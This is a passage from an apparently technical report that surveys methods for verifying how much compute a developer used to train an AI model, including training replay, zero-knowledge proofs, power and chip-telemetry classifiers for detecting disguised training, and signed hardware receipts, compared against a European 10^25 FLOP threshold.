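- Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, had the trainer calculate in higher precision and record how it rounded. They replayed the training of models with up to 117 million parameters exactly on three types of Nvidia GPU.
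- *Verde* (2025) fixed the order of operations instead. This added about 300 per cent to the training time of a small language model on some machines, and it worked only for programs running on a single GPU.
- Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, worked out how several generations of Nvidia chips round and add, and reproduced their matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. The developer doesn't have to change or slow down its training.
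- *OPEN-1B* provides a complete pre-training run of which anyone can check any step, on Nvidia GPUs, ordinary processors or Apple computers.
- *CertiSum* (2026) produced identical results on AMD and Nvidia GPUs in a 4-bit format, even when the work was divided among the chips in a different way. It was often faster than ordinary 16-bit training.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) combines replay with sealed records for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. The trainer registers the settings in advance, records its work and seals the record. The auditor chooses which steps to repeat only after the record is sealed, so the trainer can't predict which ones will be checked. The version its developers tested does not yet prove that the training data came from the agreed dataset.

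None of these projects appears to have replayed part of a training run near 10^25 FLOP. Such a run would use thousands of chips and often a mixture-of-experts design.

### Rollouts and synthetic data

Proof-of-training-data doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the developer has to fix the data before training, but the model generates its rollouts during training. Shavit also left this problem open. The method could therefore confirm only 7.56 × 10^24 of the example model's 1.084 × 10^25 FLOP, and the confirmed part would be below the European threshold.

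An inspector could check rollouts separately by running the saved weights again and comparing the text. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that this can give identical output on Nvidia hardware at full speed if the software avoids one class of operations whose order varies. The developer must record the chip type, the exact weights, how it divided the work among chips, and which requests the chips processed together. The same method would work for synthetic data if the developer still had the generator.

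Discarded text is harder to check. Replaying the text the developer kept proves which model wrote it, but doesn't show how much other text the model wrote. The example model's developer discarded 3 trillion tokens of synthetic data and 4 trillion tokens of rollouts, which took 1.76 × 10^24 FLOP to generate. An inspector who perfectly verified everything else would count 9.08 × 10^24 FLOP and conclude that the model was below the threshold. To find the rest, the inspector would need a record of everything the chips did.

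### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an inspector that it performed a computation correctly without revealing the weights or the data. In principle, it could confirm every step of a training run, and so the amount of compute, but producing the proof takes far too long. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), the method in *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) can prove the forward and backward passes of a network with 10 million parameters in tens of seconds. This seems to be about the largest size for which anyone has proved full training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites another system that needs about 15 minutes for each training step of an image model called VGG-11. With batches of 16 million tokens, the example model's pre-training would have 1.1 million steps, and proving them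 one after another would take 32 years even if each were as easy as a step of VGG-11. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by covering only a small set of added weights. The method in *zkLLMPoT* handles a model with 13 billion parameters in 131 seconds, for the operations it covers, but it proves how well the finished model performs on texts chosen by an auditor. The proof takes the same time however long the training lasted, so it provides no information about training compute.

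### Recognising training from measurements

Training and text generation use a chip differently, so an observer may be able to distinguish them without seeing the code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests that cloud companies could begin with data they already collect for billing. It cites a 2022 classifier that identified AI workloads with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but warns this result may not apply to the largest clusters.

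Tests in 2026 achieved higher accuracy:

| Test | What it measured | Ordinary workloads | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in readings, once a second, on nine types of GPU | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one H200 | 97% classified correctly | At least 99% caught for three methods of disguise, 48–88% for a fourth |
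| Kimpson | Current to one H200 | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of recordings flagged |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole data centre | At least 96% of training caught | At least 87% of runs caught over a day |

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses a classifier to detect hidden training from readings such as power, temperature and memory use, which Nvidia chips provide with no added overhead. The classifier worked fairly well on types of data-centre chip that were not in its training data. However, the operator's own software collects these readings, so a regulator could rely on them only if the hardware protected them from tampering.

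An external sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's power cable and recorded 17 language models and 25 other workloads. They found that a brief dip in power when the software adjusts the weights is a particularly clear sign of training. Looking for that dip raised detection of the fourth disguise to at least 98 per cent. All the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

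Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. The method needs no examples of disguised training, but the permitted work must be recorded completely and honestly. It detected all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds. The false-alarm rate is low for one chip, but the same rate on 8,192 chips for 27 days would produce about 600,000 false alarms, so an inspector would have to look for patterns across many chips.

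A meter on a building's power supply would be much easier to install. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular rise and fall in power as chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. In small-scale tests, the most effective way to hide this rhythm required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to train an equally good model. The power data came from a simulation, and other computing tasks with a similar rhythm can also trigger the detector.

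Even a perfect classifier would not verify a reported figure. On the example model's cluster, it would identify 6.77 million H100-hours of training, which at 40 per cent utilisation gives 9.66 × 10^24 FLOP. That total includes the abandoned run, which doesn't count towards the reported figure, and omits the compute used for rollouts and synthetic data, which does. Generating text took more than half of the chip-hours that the provider has to report, and sensor readings from this work would look much like those from answering customers' queries.

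*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the hidden computation a chip could have done given the power it drew, which is more useful for a threshold. Such a limit would include rollouts and discarded text but, like a cloud invoice, it would also include work that the provider doesn't have to report.

Network sensors could help track data that comes from outside the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a cluster, so that an auditor can later demand the data behind any hash. If a provider bought synthetic text, the device would record its arrival but not how much compute the supplier used to generate it.

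### Counting operations on the chip

Chips could also measure their own activity. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters that would record clock cycles or other indicators of activity and sign the readings with a secret key, so that a regulator could confirm which chip they came from. Clock cycles show how long a chip was active, which is closer to chip-hours than to FLOP.

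*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor would attach a signed receipt to each result the chip passed on, recording the operations that produced it. An inspector could trace the receipts from the final model back to its random starting weights and add up the operations to get the model's training compute.

The companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), also covers data from outside the cluster, since the computation used to produce it would otherwise be missing from the total. The log would record the hash and amount of all such data, and an auditor could certify that people had written it. A log with a million separate sources would take up only about 30 megabytes. A third report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025),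 includes the amount of reinforcement learning in its list of claims that such chips could support.

Receipts could cover both rollouts and synthetic data, but the designers would have to adapt them to the European rules. A receipt attached to a kept answer wouldn't cover discarded answers, so the chips would also have to log results that they never passed on. The processor would have to leave out recomputed forward passes, which the provider doesn't have to report.

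### What exists now

The signed identity check is the only one of these components on general sale. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Nvidia's H100 has keys built in at manufacture, starts only with signed firmware and lets others verify this remotely. Cloud customers use these features to protect their data. The paper describes a substantial but narrowing gap between these features and a system that could withstand a hostile government with physical access to the chips.

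| Component | Stage in late 2026 | Verifies the reported figure? | Rollouts and synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed chip identity and firmware | On sale | No | Not covered |
| Replay of sampled segments | Laboratory, on small models | Yes, for pre-training and fine-tuning | Kept text only, with extra records |
| Memorisation tests | Laboratory, up to 1 billion parameters | No, only that the model trained on declared data | Not rollouts; synthetic text only as training data |
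| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | Laboratory, about 10 million parameters | Yes, in principle | Not demonstrated |
| Classification from chip readings or current | Laboratory, up to eight chips | No, only that training took place | Look like other text generation |
| Classification from a building's power | Simulation | No, only that a regular cycle took place | Not covered |
| Hashing of network traffic | Design | No | Records outside data, but not its compute |
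| Weight snapshots on chips | Proposal | Only together with replay | Not solved for rollouts |
| Signed receipts for operations | Proposal | Yes | Yes, if chips also log discarded text |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that within three years, chips could recognise training from changes to the weights in memory. It considered numerical precision an unreliable sign because developers also use 8-bit numbers for training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposed six layers of verification, modelled partly on nuclear inspections. Using several layers seems sensible because each method leaves a lot out.

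Regulators could begin with transcripts, which need no new hardware. Shavit suggested that companies publish hashes of their transcripts, since the hashes reveal nothing about the model. If the example model's developer sent the AI Office a hash of its data, settings and latest checkpoint after every 100 billion tokens, that would make 180 hashes during pre-training. The developer could not alter those records later without detection, and an inspector could use them to replay parts of the training once exact replay works at that scale. The developer could add its generation logs, including discarded text, to the same hashes. It then could not rewrite the logs undetected after learning that its total was close to 10^25, although the hashes would not prove that the logs were complete.
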